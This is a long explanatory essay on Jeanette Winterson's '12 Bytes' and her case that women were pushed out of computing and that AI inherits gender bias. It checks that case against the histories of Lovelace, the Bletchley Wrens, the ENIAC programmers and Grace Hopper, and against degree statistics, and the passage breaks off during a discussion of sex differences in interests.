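# Jeanette Winterson on women's exclusion from computing and gender bias in AI

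## How Winterson came to write about women and computing, 2018 to 2021

*12 Bytes* (2021) is a collection of twelve essays by the English novelist Jeanette Winterson about the history and future of computing and artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. Much of the book is about other subjects, including the Industrial Revolution, Buddhism, vampires and the prospect of never dying, but in several essays Winterson argues that women were among the first computer programmers, and that few work in the field now because they were pushed out and then forgotten. She also argues that AI reproduces the old prejudice when mostly men build it, using records that mostly men wrote.

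Winterson is a novelist, not an engineer. Her adoptive parents, Pentecostal Christians in the Lancashire town of Accrington, raised her to be a missionary. She left home at 16, read English at Oxford, and became famous at 25 with *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* (1985), a novel in which a girl raised by parents much like hers comes out as a lesbian (Cripps, *Jeanette Winterson*, 2022). In 2012 she became Professor of New Writing at the University of Manchester. "I am a writer," she told The Irish Times (*Jeanette Winterson*, 2023), "but I also subscribe to New Scientist." She said she wanted to get the conversation about AI away from the "tech bros" and into the mainstream.

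### From Kurzweil to the Dimbleby Lecture

Winterson dates her close interest in AI to 2009, when she read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts superintelligent machines and people who outgrow their biological limits. She read it twice, once for the sense and once for the detail. In her introduction to the essays, which Penguin prints as an extract in *12 Bytes* (2023), she writes that she then read *New Scientist*, *Wired* and the technology pieces in the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic* every week. She also followed the money in the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*, and picked up new science and technology books as they came out.

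That is serious reading, though mostly of journalism and popular science, and it shows in *12 Bytes*. In *Freewheeling Futures*, a review that admires the book's range, Allington sensed that Winterson had knowingly set complications aside. He had just read *Atlas of AI* by the scholar Kate Crawford, and found that Crawford engages more rigorously with her sources, while Winterson allows herself to speculate. *12 Bytes* is therefore a good guide to what Winterson thinks, but its history needs checking against the work of people who have used the archives.

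Winterson also wrote about virtual worlds and AI before 2009, so that year is only an approximate starting point. Martori (2022), in *Heteronormative Technology*, finds a passage on virtual worlds and virtual lovers in Winterson's *Written on the Body* (1992), and *The PowerBook* (2000) is a novel about an online relationship. *The Stone Gods* (2007) has a robot heroine, Spike. Winterson told The Brooklyn Rail (2008) that the science in that book was accurate, and that researchers were working on AI to enhance human beings and to create an independent robot.

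Spike is an early sketch of Winterson's later claim about bias. Fourteen years before *12 Bytes*, Winterson imagined a brilliant machine with its makers' assumptions about women built in. Spike is the most advanced member of a spaceship's crew, but she looks like a film star because, she explains, her makers thought she "would be good for boys on the mission". Her designers gave her a gender, and Devanny (2026), in *Radical and Regressive*, points out that she cannot get free of it even though she calls gender a human concept.

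Winterson first presented the subject to a large audience in 2018, as a political issue, when she gave the Richard Dimbleby Lecture, a televised talk held almost every year since 1972 in memory of a BBC broadcaster. She spoke on 6 June in the Robing Room of the House of Lords, a hundred years after the first British women won the right to vote. She was only the sixth woman to give the lecture, according to The University of Manchester's *Professor Jeanette Winterson to deliver the Dimbleby Lecture* (2018). The university billed the talk as one about the suffragettes and recent campaigns for equality, as did the BBC in its listing, *The Richard Dimbleby Lecture* (2018), and neither mentioned technology.

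The published version did discuss technology. Canongate brought it out that November as *Courage Calls to Courage Everywhere*, a very small book that also reprints a 1913 speech by the suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst. The opening pages, which Waterstones (2018) offers as a sample, cover the fight for the vote, but in them Winterson promises "a little futurology" further on. People who read the whole book have reported what that futurology contained.

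The fullest account is Rhoda Neville's review for DURA, *Courage Calls to Courage Everywhere* (2019). Neville reports that Winterson quoted Jack Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good thought AI would be the last human invention, because after it humans would no longer make the major decisions. Winterson then said that women made up 18% of computer science graduates and that she wanted many more. Neville doesn't say which country the figure describes.

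One Goodreads reviewer of *Courage Calls to Courage Everywhere* found the book's move from #MeToo to AI odd and attributed it to Winterson's worry about how male Silicon Valley is. Another quoted her warning that the future must not become "a new exclusion zone" for women. A third, who disliked Winterson's enthusiasm for technology, noted that she at least asks whether AI could be the worst thing ever to happen to women.

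The change of subject makes some sense, because the vote gave women a share in public decisions. If Good was right and machines will make the big decisions, the next thing to fight for is a share in making the machines. According to one of the Goodreads reviewers, Winterson also argued in the lecture that women's brains are not wired differently from men's, and that social programming teaches people to think they are. She needs this premise later. None of these readers mentions early women programmers or any account of how a male workforce would produce a biased machine. Those parts of the argument seem to have come afterwards.

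### From Frankissstein to 12 Bytes

The novel *Frankissstein* (2019) came next. It tells two stories, one about Mary Shelley as she writes *Frankenstein* and one about a transgender doctor, Ry Shelley, in a near future of robots and brain uploads. Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, is in the background of the historical story at first and later enters it as what The Spinoff calls a pinnacle of women's achievement. In the modern story, Winterson contrasts two men's visions of AI. Ron Lord sells sex robots that never say no. Victor Stein, a scientist, expects AI to do away with labels such as male and female, and when someone in his audience asks whether women will be the first to become obsolete, he replies that AI "need not replicate outmoded gender prejudices". The novel does not choose between the two visions, and Winterson was still working through both two years later.

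*12 Bytes* grew out of the research for *Frankissstein*, according to Lauren Elkin's review in Air Mail (2021). Thomas-Corr (2021), in *Jeanette Winterson's vision of the future of AI is messianic*, wrote less kindly that Winterson clearly had more to say about AI than she could shoehorn into a novel. The essays came out in Britain in July 2021 and in the United States that October. The title refers to the byte, a small unit of computer data made up of eight bits, and presents the book as twelve short pieces. Winterson calls her aim modest. She wants people who think they are not much interested in AI to find the stories engaging and sometimes frightening.

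The book has four parts, which Winterson calls zones. "The Past" goes back to the Industrial Revolution and the first designs for computers. "What's Your Superpower" is the philosophical part, with essays on religion, matter and immortality. "Sex and Other Stories" deals with bodies, love and gender, and "The Future" with what may be coming. Four of the essays carry the argument about women:

- "Love(lace) Actually" starts from Lovelace. As Fantasy Literature's *12 Bytes* summarises it, the essay goes on to the women who worked without credit on ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, and to the barriers that women have met in mathematics and computing.
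- "The Future Isn't Female" is about discrimination in science and technology, according to Koning (2022), in her review *12 Bytes*. Koning was then a graduate student in computer science. Moody, in her own review *12 Bytes*, quotes a line from the essay saying that Lovelace "was seen as a fluke".
- "Hot for a Bot" is about sex robots.
- "Fuck the Binary" asks whether AI could loosen the division of people into male and female.

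In her introduction, Winterson explains that she turned to this history to find out why so few women "seem to be interested in computing science", and asks, "Was it always the case?"

Asking why women are not *interested* leaves room for a common answer, that women on the whole prefer other work. Her follow-up question challenges that answer. If women once programmed computers in large numbers, a fixed female dislike of computers cannot explain why so few do so now. Winterson also firmly rejects the idea that men have a natural talent for computing. "Men invented the geek-gene," she writes, in a line Stubbings quotes in *The internet of things*, "and then worshipped it as God-given." But the history alone does not settle the matter, because jobs change too, and a woman who liked programming in 1950 might not have liked what the job became.

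### The argument in four steps

A *program* is a sequence of instructions that a machine can carry out. A washing machine runs one when it fills with water, heats it to 40 degrees, turns the drum for half an hour, drains and spins. *Training data* are the records, texts or images from which an AI system learns its patterns. A junk-mail filter, for example, learns from thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not, rather than from a complete list of written rules.

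*Gender bias* in an AI system is a systematic difference in how it treats or portrays women and men that their relevant characteristics do not justify. For example, a bank's system is biased if it regularly offers women smaller loans than men with the same income, debts and repayment record. It is not gender bias when a pharmacy's system asks only women about pregnancy before suggesting a medicine, because there is a good medical reason for the difference.

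Winterson is an essayist and does not set her case out like a proof. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Women were there at the start of computing.
2. Others pushed them out, and the usual histories forgot them.
3. Men now build most AI.
4. The systems therefore carry gender bias.

Reviewers found each of these in the book, with varying enthusiasm. Poole (2021) thought Winterson ably rebuts the "dumb prejudice" that women are no good with computers, using stories from early computing. Thomas-Corr called the history of women's exclusion fairly familiar by now. Kirkus Reviews quotes Winterson's complaint that the number of women taking computing degrees is falling.

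The first three steps are historical or statistical claims. Letters, staff lists and payrolls can show who programmed the early machines and what happened to them afterwards, and a count of graduates and employees can show how many of the people who build AI are men. (The word "pushed" implies a cause, since women might have left for reasons of their own, but employers' rules and habits are also a matter of record.) The fourth step is a causal claim, which no count of employees can prove. Proving it requires comparing similar systems made by different people, or from different data, with as little else changed as possible. Someone could therefore accept everything Winterson says about the past and still reasonably doubt her claim about the machines.

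Her reviewers do not all describe that fourth step in the same way. Thomas-Corr writes that the falling number of women who study computer science "helps explain" why the data sets behind AI lean so strongly towards men. That inference is too quick, because a system learns from its data regardless of who builds it. A junk-mail filter learns from the mail that people sent, and an all-female team that trained a system on a century of newspapers would start with the same slant as any other team using them.

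Stubbings reports a better version, in which Winterson treats data sets as stories and worries about what follows if those stories are "overwhelmingly male-authored and male-centric". Here the men wrote the records and need not have built the system. *Data bias* is bias that a system takes from its records, whoever builds it. *Design bias* comes from the builders' choices about what the system is for, how to label the examples, which tests to run and when the results are good enough to release. The two can mix, since builders also choose which records to use and whether to correct them.

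As a remedy, Winterson wants more women, more people of colour and more people trained in the humanities "invited to the table", in a passage that Publishers Weekly's *12 Bytes* (2021) quotes. They could change the design choices fairly soon, but they cannot change what earlier generations wrote down, so they would have to notice the slant in it and address it.

Winterson does not think the bias is inevitable. The "therefore" in the fourth step is a prediction about what happens if nobody intervenes. In "Fuck the Binary", she writes that AI is at present a tool, and that how people use it depends on the stories they live by. She even suggests that it might become "a portal into a value-free gender and race experience". Scholars and critics disagree about how hopeful she is. Martori finds her pessimistic, because a sexist society will go on making sexist technology, while Thomas-Corr considers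 her an evangelist who has fallen for the industry's hype. Devanny finds both radical hope and a warning in her work, which fits the text best.

Winterson also had the machines of 2021 in mind. In *A Dozen More Bytes*, a lecture that mixes praise with objections, Keane (2025) notes that Winterson wrote well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Her examples of AI in daily life were targeted advertisements, facial recognition, simple chatbots and internet-connected fridges.

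## Women programmers from Ada Lovelace to Grace Hopper, 1843 to the 1960s

Winterson starts with Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), the daughter of the poet Lord Byron. In the opening pages of "Love(lace) Actually", which the Dutch publisher of *Twaalf bytes* offers as a sample, she calls Lovelace the world's first computer programmer and says that the computer did not exist yet.

That computer was the Analytical Engine, designed by the English mathematician Charles Babbage. His earlier Difference Engine could only tabulate a family of simple formulas. The Analytical Engine would have carried out any sequence of arithmetical operations, in an order controlled by punched cards like those used in Jacquard looms. Babbage planned a "store" for a thousand 40-digit numbers and a "mill" to do the arithmetic, but he never built the machine.

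In October 1842 Luigi Menabrea, an Italian army engineer who had heard Babbage lecture in Turin, published a description of the design in French. Lovelace translated it and added seven notes, labelled A to G, which filled 41 pages compared with 25 for the translation. The translation and notes appeared together in 1843 under her initials. They were her only publication, and she is famous as a programmer because of the last note.

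### Note G, step by step

Note G sets out how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turn up in formulas for adding powers, such as 1³ + 2³ + 3³ and so on. They follow no obvious pattern, and the usual way to find one is to work it out from those before it. Lovelace told Babbage in July 1843 that she wanted to show the engine working out an "implicit function" that no human had worked out first. "Implicit" means that an equation fixes the answer without giving a direct formula for it. (The Dutch edition of Winterson's essay prints "explicit", which loses the point.)

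Lovelace labelled the numbers B1, B3, B5 and B7. Modern books call the same numbers B2, B4, B6 and B8. Her equation, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, is:

0 = −(1/2) · (2n − 1)/(2n + 1) + B1 · (2n/2) + B3 · 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/(2 · 3 · 4) + …

Each new value of n brings in one new Bernoulli number, multiplied by 1, and the sum stops there. With n = 1 the equation is −(1/2)(1/3) + B1 = 0, so B1 = 1/6. With n = 2 it becomes:

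−(1/2)(3/5) + 2 · B1 + B3 = 0

Putting in B1 = 1/6 gives −3/10 + 1/3 + B3 = 0, so B3 = −1/30. The next round uses both values and gives B5 = 1/42.

The table in Note G sets out the next round, n = 4, which calculates B7. Each of its 25 rows gives an operation, the columns of the store that supply the numbers, and the column that receives the result. The first three rows produce 2n, 2n − 1 and 2n + 1. The fourth divides one of these by another, but the printed table has the fraction upside down. Braces mark a group of rows for the engine to repeat. Wolfram (2015), in *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*, ran a modern version of the method and found that it works with the fourth row corrected. He estimates that the engine would have needed about five seconds. The answer is −1/30 again, by coincidence.

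I think it is fair to call Lovelace's table a program. Wolfram, himself a software designer, calls it in effect an "execution trace", a record of what the machine does at each step in one particular case. The table is not a deck of cards ready to load, but anyone who understood the engine could have made the cards from it.

### How much of it was hers

In the same July letter, Lovelace asked Babbage to "give me the necessary data & formulae". In his 1864 autobiography, he recalled that she had chosen the examples and done the algebra for all of them except the Bernoulli numbers. He wrote that he did that one to save her the trouble, and that she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake". So the algebra for the Bernoulli numbers began with Babbage, but the table looks like her work, judging by her letters from that summer. In them she complains of the "quagmire & botheration" the numbers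 had got her into, and later reports that her husband is inking over her pencilled version. Wolfram concludes that Babbage helped and commented but that she drove the project.

Other historians thought Lovelace could not have done so, because she did not know enough mathematics. Dorothy Stein made this case in a 1985 biography. Allan Bromley wrote in 1990 that there was no evidence Lovelace ever prepared a program, and Bruce Collier called her "the most overrated figure in the history of computing". *An Enchantress of Number?*, a 2024 reassessment in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, re-examines Stein's evidence and finds it much weaker than it looks.

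Some of that evidence was never very damaging. In 1835 Lovelace could not derive the formula for the sine of a difference of two angles from the one for a sum. A pupil today would put in a negative angle, but her textbook, published in 1800, used geometry and never mentioned negative angles. When she translated Menabrea, she also copied a meaningless "cos", the French printer's error for *cas* ("case"). Babbage and, a century later, Alan Turing also missed the error, and nobody corrected it in print until 1953.

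Stein's most serious evidence was a set of letters from Lovelace to her tutor, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. In them, Lovelace fails to solve a fairly easy problem and calls such equations "complete Will-o'-the-Wisps". Stein dated the letters to November 1842, just before Lovelace's work on Babbage's engine. But one of De Morgan's replies in the same exchange is dated "Novr. 14/40", so Lovelace was struggling near the start of her course. A year later she was studying second-order differential equations.

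The redating removes the main reason to think Note G was beyond Lovelace's ability. The article acknowledges that this does not prove she wrote the note alone, and Thomas Misa, in his 2016 survey of the dispute, called the notes the product of "an intense intellectual collaboration".

The word "first" is also a problem because Wolfram found earlier sketches among Babbage's papers. They date from 1837 and 1838 and show how the engine would solve simple equations and multiply polynomials, though none is as sophisticated as Note G. Lovelace published the first elaborate program, with Babbage's help, but Winterson claims more than that in her shorter description.

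Winterson is also imprecise about other details. She says De Morgan wrote that Lovelace could become an original mathematical investigator, but he wrote that he would have predicted this of a young man bound for Cambridge who showed the same powers. His actual words would have supported her argument better, since no British university then admitted women. She also credits Lovelace with inspiring the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing certainly read Lovelace, but in his 1950 paper he argued against her remark that the engine could not "originate anything", which is the sixth of nine objections he tried to answer.

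### Operators at Bletchley Park

In the Penguin extract from her introduction, Winterson writes that fast calculation is "how it all started" at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where human teams could not keep up with the German Enigma codes. This account conflates two machines. The Bombe, which the codebreakers used against Enigma, was an electromechanical device that only searched for possible settings. Colossus was electronic and much closer to a computer, but they used it against a different cipher, which the German army used for teleprinter messages.

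Women made up roughly three-quarters of Bletchley's staff by the end of the war, and members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, ran both machines. On a Bombe, a Wren fitted the rotating drums and plugged in the cables at the back, following a "menu" that codebreakers had drawn up from a guess at part of the message. When the machine stopped, she noted its position and passed it on for checking. The work was exhausting and allowed few mistakes, but it involved operating the machine, not deciding what it should do.

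Colossus operators had more to decide. In *Recoding Gender*, Abbate (2012) describes how, to test a wheel pattern that a cryptographer had chosen, a Wren ran the message through the machine on a loop of paper tape and set switches to count certain letters. The counts looked random if the pattern was wrong and uneven, as they are in German, if it was right. Joining the tape also took skill. Dorothy Du Boisson remembered that after many experiments the Wrens settled on special glue, a warm clamp and French chalk to make a join that would survive the machine's speed.

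Setting those switches was a limited kind of programming, and Abbate calls it programming. Other people did most of the codebreaking, which meant working out what to test and why. A few of them were women, including Joan Clarke, who worked on naval Enigma, but at first nobody expected the Wrens to understand the logic of the machine they ran. Bletchley is good evidence that women were present at the start of electronic computing, but weaker evidence that they were its programmers.

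### The ENIAC six

ENIAC is stronger evidence for Winterson's argument. The US Army paid engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School to build the machine because the army needed firing tables, which showed gunners how to aim. Until then, human computers had calculated the tables. About two hundred women did this work during the war, according to *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999). One of them, Kathleen McNulty, described calculating a shell's position every tenth of a second, and at even shorter intervals near the speed of sound, allowing for gravity, air pressure and temperature. The army graded her job "subprofessional".

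In 1945 the army picked six of the women to program ENIAC: McNulty, Frances Bilas, Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Betty Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. Herman Goldstine, the army's officer on the project, told Light that he had chosen six of the best. But in the women's recollections, which Fritz printed in *The Women of ENIAC* in 1996, a supervisor, Lila Todd, says that her superiors asked for people the sections "could spare". Jennings was the second reserve, and got in because one woman would not give up a nice apartment and the first reserve was on holiday in Missouri.

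ENIAC did not at first store a program in its memory, so changing the problem meant rewiring the machine. Units called accumulators each held a number and could add to it, while other units multiplied or divided. Banks of switches called function tables held data such as air resistance. The programmers ran cables between the units to carry numbers, and more cables to carry the pulses that started each operation when the previous one finished. Switches on each unit determined what it did when a pulse arrived.

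To calculate a shell's path, the machine took the shell's current position and speed, worked out the effect of gravity and drag, calculated the position and speed a fraction of a second later, and repeated the process. A unit called the master programmer controlled the repeats. Many operations ran at the same time, so the women devised a notation to keep track of them.

The women who programmed ENIAC had no manual and nobody to teach them programming, so they worked from wiring diagrams and questioned the engineers. Wescoff and Lichterman calculated a test trajectory by hand, exactly as the machine would do it, so that the team could check each step. Abbate credits Snyder with the break point, which programmers still use to stop a program partway and inspect the results.

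The night before the public demonstration in February 1946, the program worked except that the simulated shell did not stop when it reached the ground. Jennings and Snyder looked for the fault until about two in the morning. Snyder worked it out in her sleep, came in, and fixed it by flipping one switch.

The six did some of their work on ENIAC as operators rather than programmers. Light writes that they programmed a nuclear weapons problem into the machine for two physicists from Los Alamos. But Jennings, in the account Fritz printed, said the physicists did the programming with help from others, and the six were only operators on that job. Her version is more believable because it reduces her own credit.

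Credit for the demonstration is more contested. Goldstine wrote in 1972 that he and his wife, Adele, a mathematician who wrote the ENIAC manual, had prepared the problems with some help from the women's supervisor "and his girls". Jennings said that she and Snyder had written the trajectory program, and both Light and Abbate accept this. The demonstration included several problems, so the Goldstines may well have prepared others, but the trajectory was the centrepiece.

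None of this reached the public. The War Department's press releases named Goldstine and the machine's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. *The New York Times* reported that ENIAC had done work that would have kept "100 trained men" busy for a year, although the people who did such work were nearly all women. Its photograph shows a man in uniform at the front and two women behind him who are hard to make out. When the army used the picture in a recruiting advertisement that October, it cropped the women out. Light allows that the army had some reason to do this, because the women were civilians.

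Historians disagree about why the job went to women. Light thinks the project's leaders saw programming as clerical work, an extension of hand calculation, and therefore as suitable for women. Abbate thinks instead that they hardly knew what programming would involve, which left the women free to make it a skilled job. Either way, the men in charge kept the hardware work for themselves and did not think programming was important.

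### Hopper and the compiler

Grace Hopper, a mathematician and US Navy officer, began programming during the Second World War on the Mark I, a large calculator at Harvard. She and her colleagues kept a notebook of working subroutines, which are reusable pieces of code, and copied them into new programs by hand. Copying was slow and caused errors, so after Hopper moved to the company that made UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, she wrote a program to do it.

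This was A-0, which Abbate dates to 1951. The programmer wrote a short list of codes, each standing for a subroutine and the numbers it should work on. A-0 found the subroutines and combined them into a complete program. It translated the codes only once, while earlier systems, called interpreters, translated them again every time the program ran, which was very slow.

Hopper called A-0 a compiler, but it mostly collected and joined code that people had already written, which is closer to what programmers now call linking. A modern compiler translates instructions written for people into instructions a machine can run. For example, it can take a line such as "price times quantity", work out its structure and generate the machine's instructions for it. Winterson's readers could easily take Hopper for the inventor of the compiler in this full modern sense. She took the first large step towards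 it, and other people, notably the IBM team behind the scientific language FORTRAN, took later ones.

In 1955 Hopper created B-0, later sold as FLOW-MATIC, the first programming language for business. It used English words in place of mathematical symbols and strongly influenced COBOL, which a committee from government and industry designed in 1959. COBOL became the standard for commercial work, partly because the Defense Department insisted that its suppliers support it. Hopper did not design COBOL by herself, though popular accounts sometimes suggest she did.

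Fritz reports that Hopper traced her first ideas about compiling to a program by Betty Holberton (formerly Betty Snyder) that generated code for sorting and merging files. The dates don't easily fit this account, since Fritz puts Holberton's program in the first half of 1952, after Abbate's date for Hopper's A-0 compiler. Hopper also said that Holberton was the best programmer she had known, but few people outside the field have heard of Holberton.

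### Erased, or just familiar?

"Erasure" is too strong a word for Hopper. In 1969 an association of data-processing managers named her its first computer sciences "Man of the Year", and by the time she retired from the navy as a rear admiral in 1986, she was a celebrity. In the review *Recoding Gender*, Beck observes that histories of computing often honour Hopper and Lovelace, and asks about the other women in the field.

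Lovelace was forgotten for a time, as were Babbage's engines. Her contemporaries had praised her lavishly, which is hard to reconcile with Winterson's remark that people saw her as a fluke. The Lovelace scholar Ursula Martin told Five Books that the British computer industry embraced Lovelace in the 1950s because it wanted a glamorous countess in its origin story. Official secrecy hid the work of both the women who operated Colossus and the men who built it.

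The word fits the ENIAC six much better. The army publicized their machine to the world and named the men who worked beside them, but not the women. Abbate says the silence lasted partly because early historians wrote mainly about hardware, which women had almost no chance to design. Light notes that even in 1996, the leading journal of computing history barely mentioned the six in its issue for ENIAC's fiftieth anniversary. Fritz's article came out two issues later.

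By the time Winterson wrote, though, the rediscovery was a quarter of a century old. Lovelace had been the subject of a film and a book in 1997, both of which *A Network or a Line?* discusses. Thomas-Corr, who also lists the NASA mathematician Katherine Johnson among Winterson's examples, found the material familiar. Fantasy Literature's reviewer had the same complaint about the Lovelace essay but praised a later one for naming women whom the field had forgotten.

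The newcomers Winterson wanted to reach had probably not read Light or Abbate. *The Observer* called her subject "a neglected narrative", in a line quoted on Penguin's British page for the book. Publishers evidently still saw it that way after *12 Bytes*. Kathy Kleiman interviewed four of the six original ENIAC programmers for her book *Proving Ground*, and the blurb at Hachette Speakers Bureau describes the story as "never told—until now".

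People also get some facts about the six women who programmed ENIAC wrong. *Working on ENIAC*, a set of slides by historians of the machine, quotes a report of a 2014 event that described the six as PhD students, although Betty Snyder's degree was in journalism.

The complaint is most justified for Lovelace, whose picture was in every new British passport from 2015 to 2020. Winterson opens with her, though she is the woman readers are most likely to have heard of and her claim to be first is the hardest to defend. It would have been better to begin with Snyder and Jennings.

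## Why women's share of computing fell, and the remedies, 1960s to 2026

In "The Future Isn't Female", Winterson blames prejudice and the culture of computing for the shortage of women in the field. She answers the idea that women lack the ability with a dry remark, quoted by Poole: "Women are as smart as men." She adds that she writes down something so obvious only because the world does not treat it as obvious. Few serious researchers disagree with her about ability. The debate among researchers is about whether employers and colleges kept women out or women preferred other work, and the evidence varies by country and decade.

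### Employers and their tests

Britain is the clearest case of women being pushed out of computing. The historian Mar Hicks documents it in *Programmed Inequality* (2017), which *Girls Who Coded* (Miltner, 2019) reviews alongside books by Abbate and Nathan Ensmenger. After the Second World War, the Treasury created a new class of low-paid civil servants, all women, to run the government's calculating and tabulating machines. The civil service introduced equal pay in the 1950s, but women in the machine grades did not benefit because no men did comparable work whose pay they could claim.

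In the 1960s computers became a symbol of modern government, and departments complained that they could not find people to run them. They already employed many women who could, but passed them over for staff from the executive grades, who were mostly men and had no technical training. Hicks also blames this policy for the failure of ICL, the government-backed British computer company. That claim is harder to prove, because ICL was competing with IBM, a far larger firm.

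Private employers also lost skilled women, usually after they had children. Stephanie Shirley founded Freelance Programmers in 1962, hired many of these women and let them work part-time from home. She signed her letters "Steve" because clients ignored letters from Stephanie. Nearly all of her first three hundred employees were women, and their projects included the black-box flight recorder for Concorde. The Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 required her to open the jobs to men.

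Abbate admires Shirley, and Elsie Shutt, who ran a similar business in the United States, for offering good work at low prices. Miltner objects that the low prices were part of the problem, because the women had to undervalue their labor to get work. The women who had left programming needed different hours. If they had left because they disliked programming, Shirley could not have staffed a company with them.

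In April 1967, *Cosmopolitan* ran an article called "The Computer Girls", which said the United States had more than 20,000 women programmers and jobs for 20,000 more. Ensmenger opens *Making Programming Masculine* with that article. He thinks the field was already turning against women when it appeared, partly because of the tests companies used to choose trainees.

Companies screened applicants for programming jobs with two kinds of test, and both favoured men, according to Stanford University's *Researcher reveals how "Computer Geeks" replaced "Computer Girls"*, a report of a talk by Ensmenger. Aptitude tests consisted largely of mathematical puzzles, and boys were more likely to have taken mathematics at school. Men could also study leaked answers through college fraternities and Elks lodges, which did not admit women. Personality tests asked applicants what they liked and disliked, and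 compared their answers with a profile of the ideal programmer.

The psychologists William Cannon and Dallis Perry drew up one such profile for the System Development Corporation, a software company. According to an account quoted in OPIG (2022), the blog of an Oxford research group, they questioned 1,400 engineers, 1,200 of them men. They concluded that programmers "don't like people".

This method is flawed because a profile of people who already have a job partly describes whom employers chose to hire. If six in seven of them are men, habits that are more common among men will look like marks of a good programmer. This is an example of data bias from decades before it became a concern in AI. Ensmenger argues in *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014) that the tests helped create the stereotype of the programmer as young, male and antisocial.

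Tests could also help women. "The Secret History of Women in Coding", an article that Donestech reposts, describes a new graduate with no experience who asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a programming job and got one. Hardly anyone had programming experience then, so employers tested for logical thinking instead. A woman without connections might well have preferred such a test to an interview.

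Abbate adds that American firms treated a college degree and mathematical training as signs of technical skill, whether or not the work needed them. Ensmenger attributes the bias to "laziness, ambiguity, and traditional male privilege" (quoted in Miltner) and regards the harm to women as mostly a side effect. Miltner wonders whether a feminist historian would have judged employers so leniently. Winterson's claim that men pushed women out is therefore best supported for the British civil service. American employers restricted entry to the field, but many of them probably gave women little thought.

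### The rise and fall in the figures

The tests of the 1960s cannot by themselves explain the later fall in women's share of computing degrees, because that share rose for years after employers adopted the tests. The US Department of Education's statistics office (NCES, 2022) reports that women took 24 of the 222 computing degrees awarded in 1966–67, the year of the *Cosmopolitan* article, or 10.8%. By 1983–84 their share had reached 37.1%.

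Degrees are not jobs, and few programmers of the 1960s had a degree in computing. Still, the popular story that women had the field and then steadily lost it is too simple. Young women were entering academic computing in growing numbers at the very time when, in that story, men were taking over. The decline came afterwards:

| Academic year | Women | Men | Women's share of US computing bachelor's degrees |
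|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 | 324 | 2,064 | 13.6% |
| 1983–84 | 12,023 | 20,416 | 37.1% |
| 1985–86 | 15,129 | 27,208 | 35.7% |
| 1995–96 | 6,749 | 17,757 | 27.5% |
| 2002–03 | 15,483 | 41,950 | 27.0% |
| 2008–09 | 6,779 | 31,213 | 17.8% |
| 2014–15 | 10,742 | 48,844 | 18.0% |
| 2020–21 | 22,953 | 81,921 | 21.9% |

Most of the fall happened in two slumps. Between 1985–86 and 1995–96 the number of women taking these degrees dropped by 55% and the number of men by 35%. Between 2002–03 and 2008–09 women's numbers fell by 56% and men's by 26%. In the boom between the slumps, both more than doubled and women's share hardly changed. Neither an unchanging hostile culture nor a fixed difference in taste would produce this pattern. When computing's prospects looked poor, women were quicker to leave it or were less likely to start.

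Women's share of computing began to fall in the mid-1980s, and the usual explanation is the home computer, which manufacturers advertised largely as a toy for boys. For *Unlocking the Clubhouse* (2002), Jane Margolis and Allan Fisher interviewed computing students at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and found that families had often bought the computer for a son or put it in his room. Boys then arrived at college with years of practice. Introductory courses often assumed that students could already program, as Computing at School notes, so a girl who was new to it could easily conclude that she had no talent.

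The home-computer explanation is plausible, but the dates fit only loosely. Students who graduated in 1985 had mostly started college in 1981, when few homes had a computer. Something else probably began the decline. Eric Roberts, a computer scientist at Stanford, has pointed to overcrowding. The number of computing degrees almost quadrupled between 1979–80 and 1985–86, and departments that could not hire enough teachers rationed places and made their courses less welcoming. Home computers would have made matters worse for girls later.

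Winterson was wrong about the United States when she complained, in a 2021 passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that the number of women taking computing degrees was falling. The number had risen every year since 2008–09 and had more than tripled, to the highest on record. Women's share was also rising, from 18.0% in the mid-2010s to 21.9%, but was still far below its 1984 level. Her statement would have been true in 1990 or 2006.

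Women took about a third of American master's degrees in computing in 2020–21, a larger share than in 1984. They earned 25.9% of the 2,595 doctorates awarded in 2024, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, another federal statistics office. More than half of those recipients held temporary visas, so the figure reflects schools in other countries as much as American ones.

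Evidence from British schools supports Winterson more strongly. In 2015, girls made up 43% of pupils taking the GCSE in information and communication technology. The government replaced that subject with computer science, which involves more programming, and in 2023 girls made up only 21% of entrants, according to the University of Reading's *Curriculum change halved girls studying computing* (2024). When the researchers asked pupils to name famous people in computing, the pupils often mentioned Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. The only women they named were Grace Hopper and Ada Lovelace.

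These shares come from two different exams taken at 16, so they cannot show that fewer British women were taking computing degrees in 2021. Most girls who sat the 2023 exam will not graduate before 2028. If the change has discouraged many of them from studying computing, Winterson's statement may still come true in Britain.

Women have not been much better represented in computing jobs than in computing education. Miltner reports that women made up about 20% of Google's engineers in 2017. Black women and Latinas together held just under 10% of American computing jobs that year, according to Frieze and Quesenberry in *Cracking the Digital Ceiling*.

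### Do women prefer other work?

Some psychologists think the main cause is a difference in what men and women, on average, like doing. Steve Stewart-Williams and Lewis Halsey made this case in 2021 for science and engineering in general. In 2009 Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong pooled surveys of about half a million people and found that men were more interested in working with things and women in working with people. The gap was 0.93 standard deviations. If interests follow a bell curve, the average man is more drawn to things than about 82% of women. Anyone who attributes the shortage of women to prejudice alone has to account for this gap.

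*The Gender-Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (2018), a cross-country study by Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary, seemed to strengthen the case. It found that in most countries girls did at least as well as boys in school science. Yet women made up a smaller share of science and technology graduates in countries with more gender equality, such as Finland, than in less equal ones, such as Algeria. Stoet and Geary suggested that women in rich, equal countries are freer to follow their interests, whereas in poorer ones the pay from a technical career matters more.

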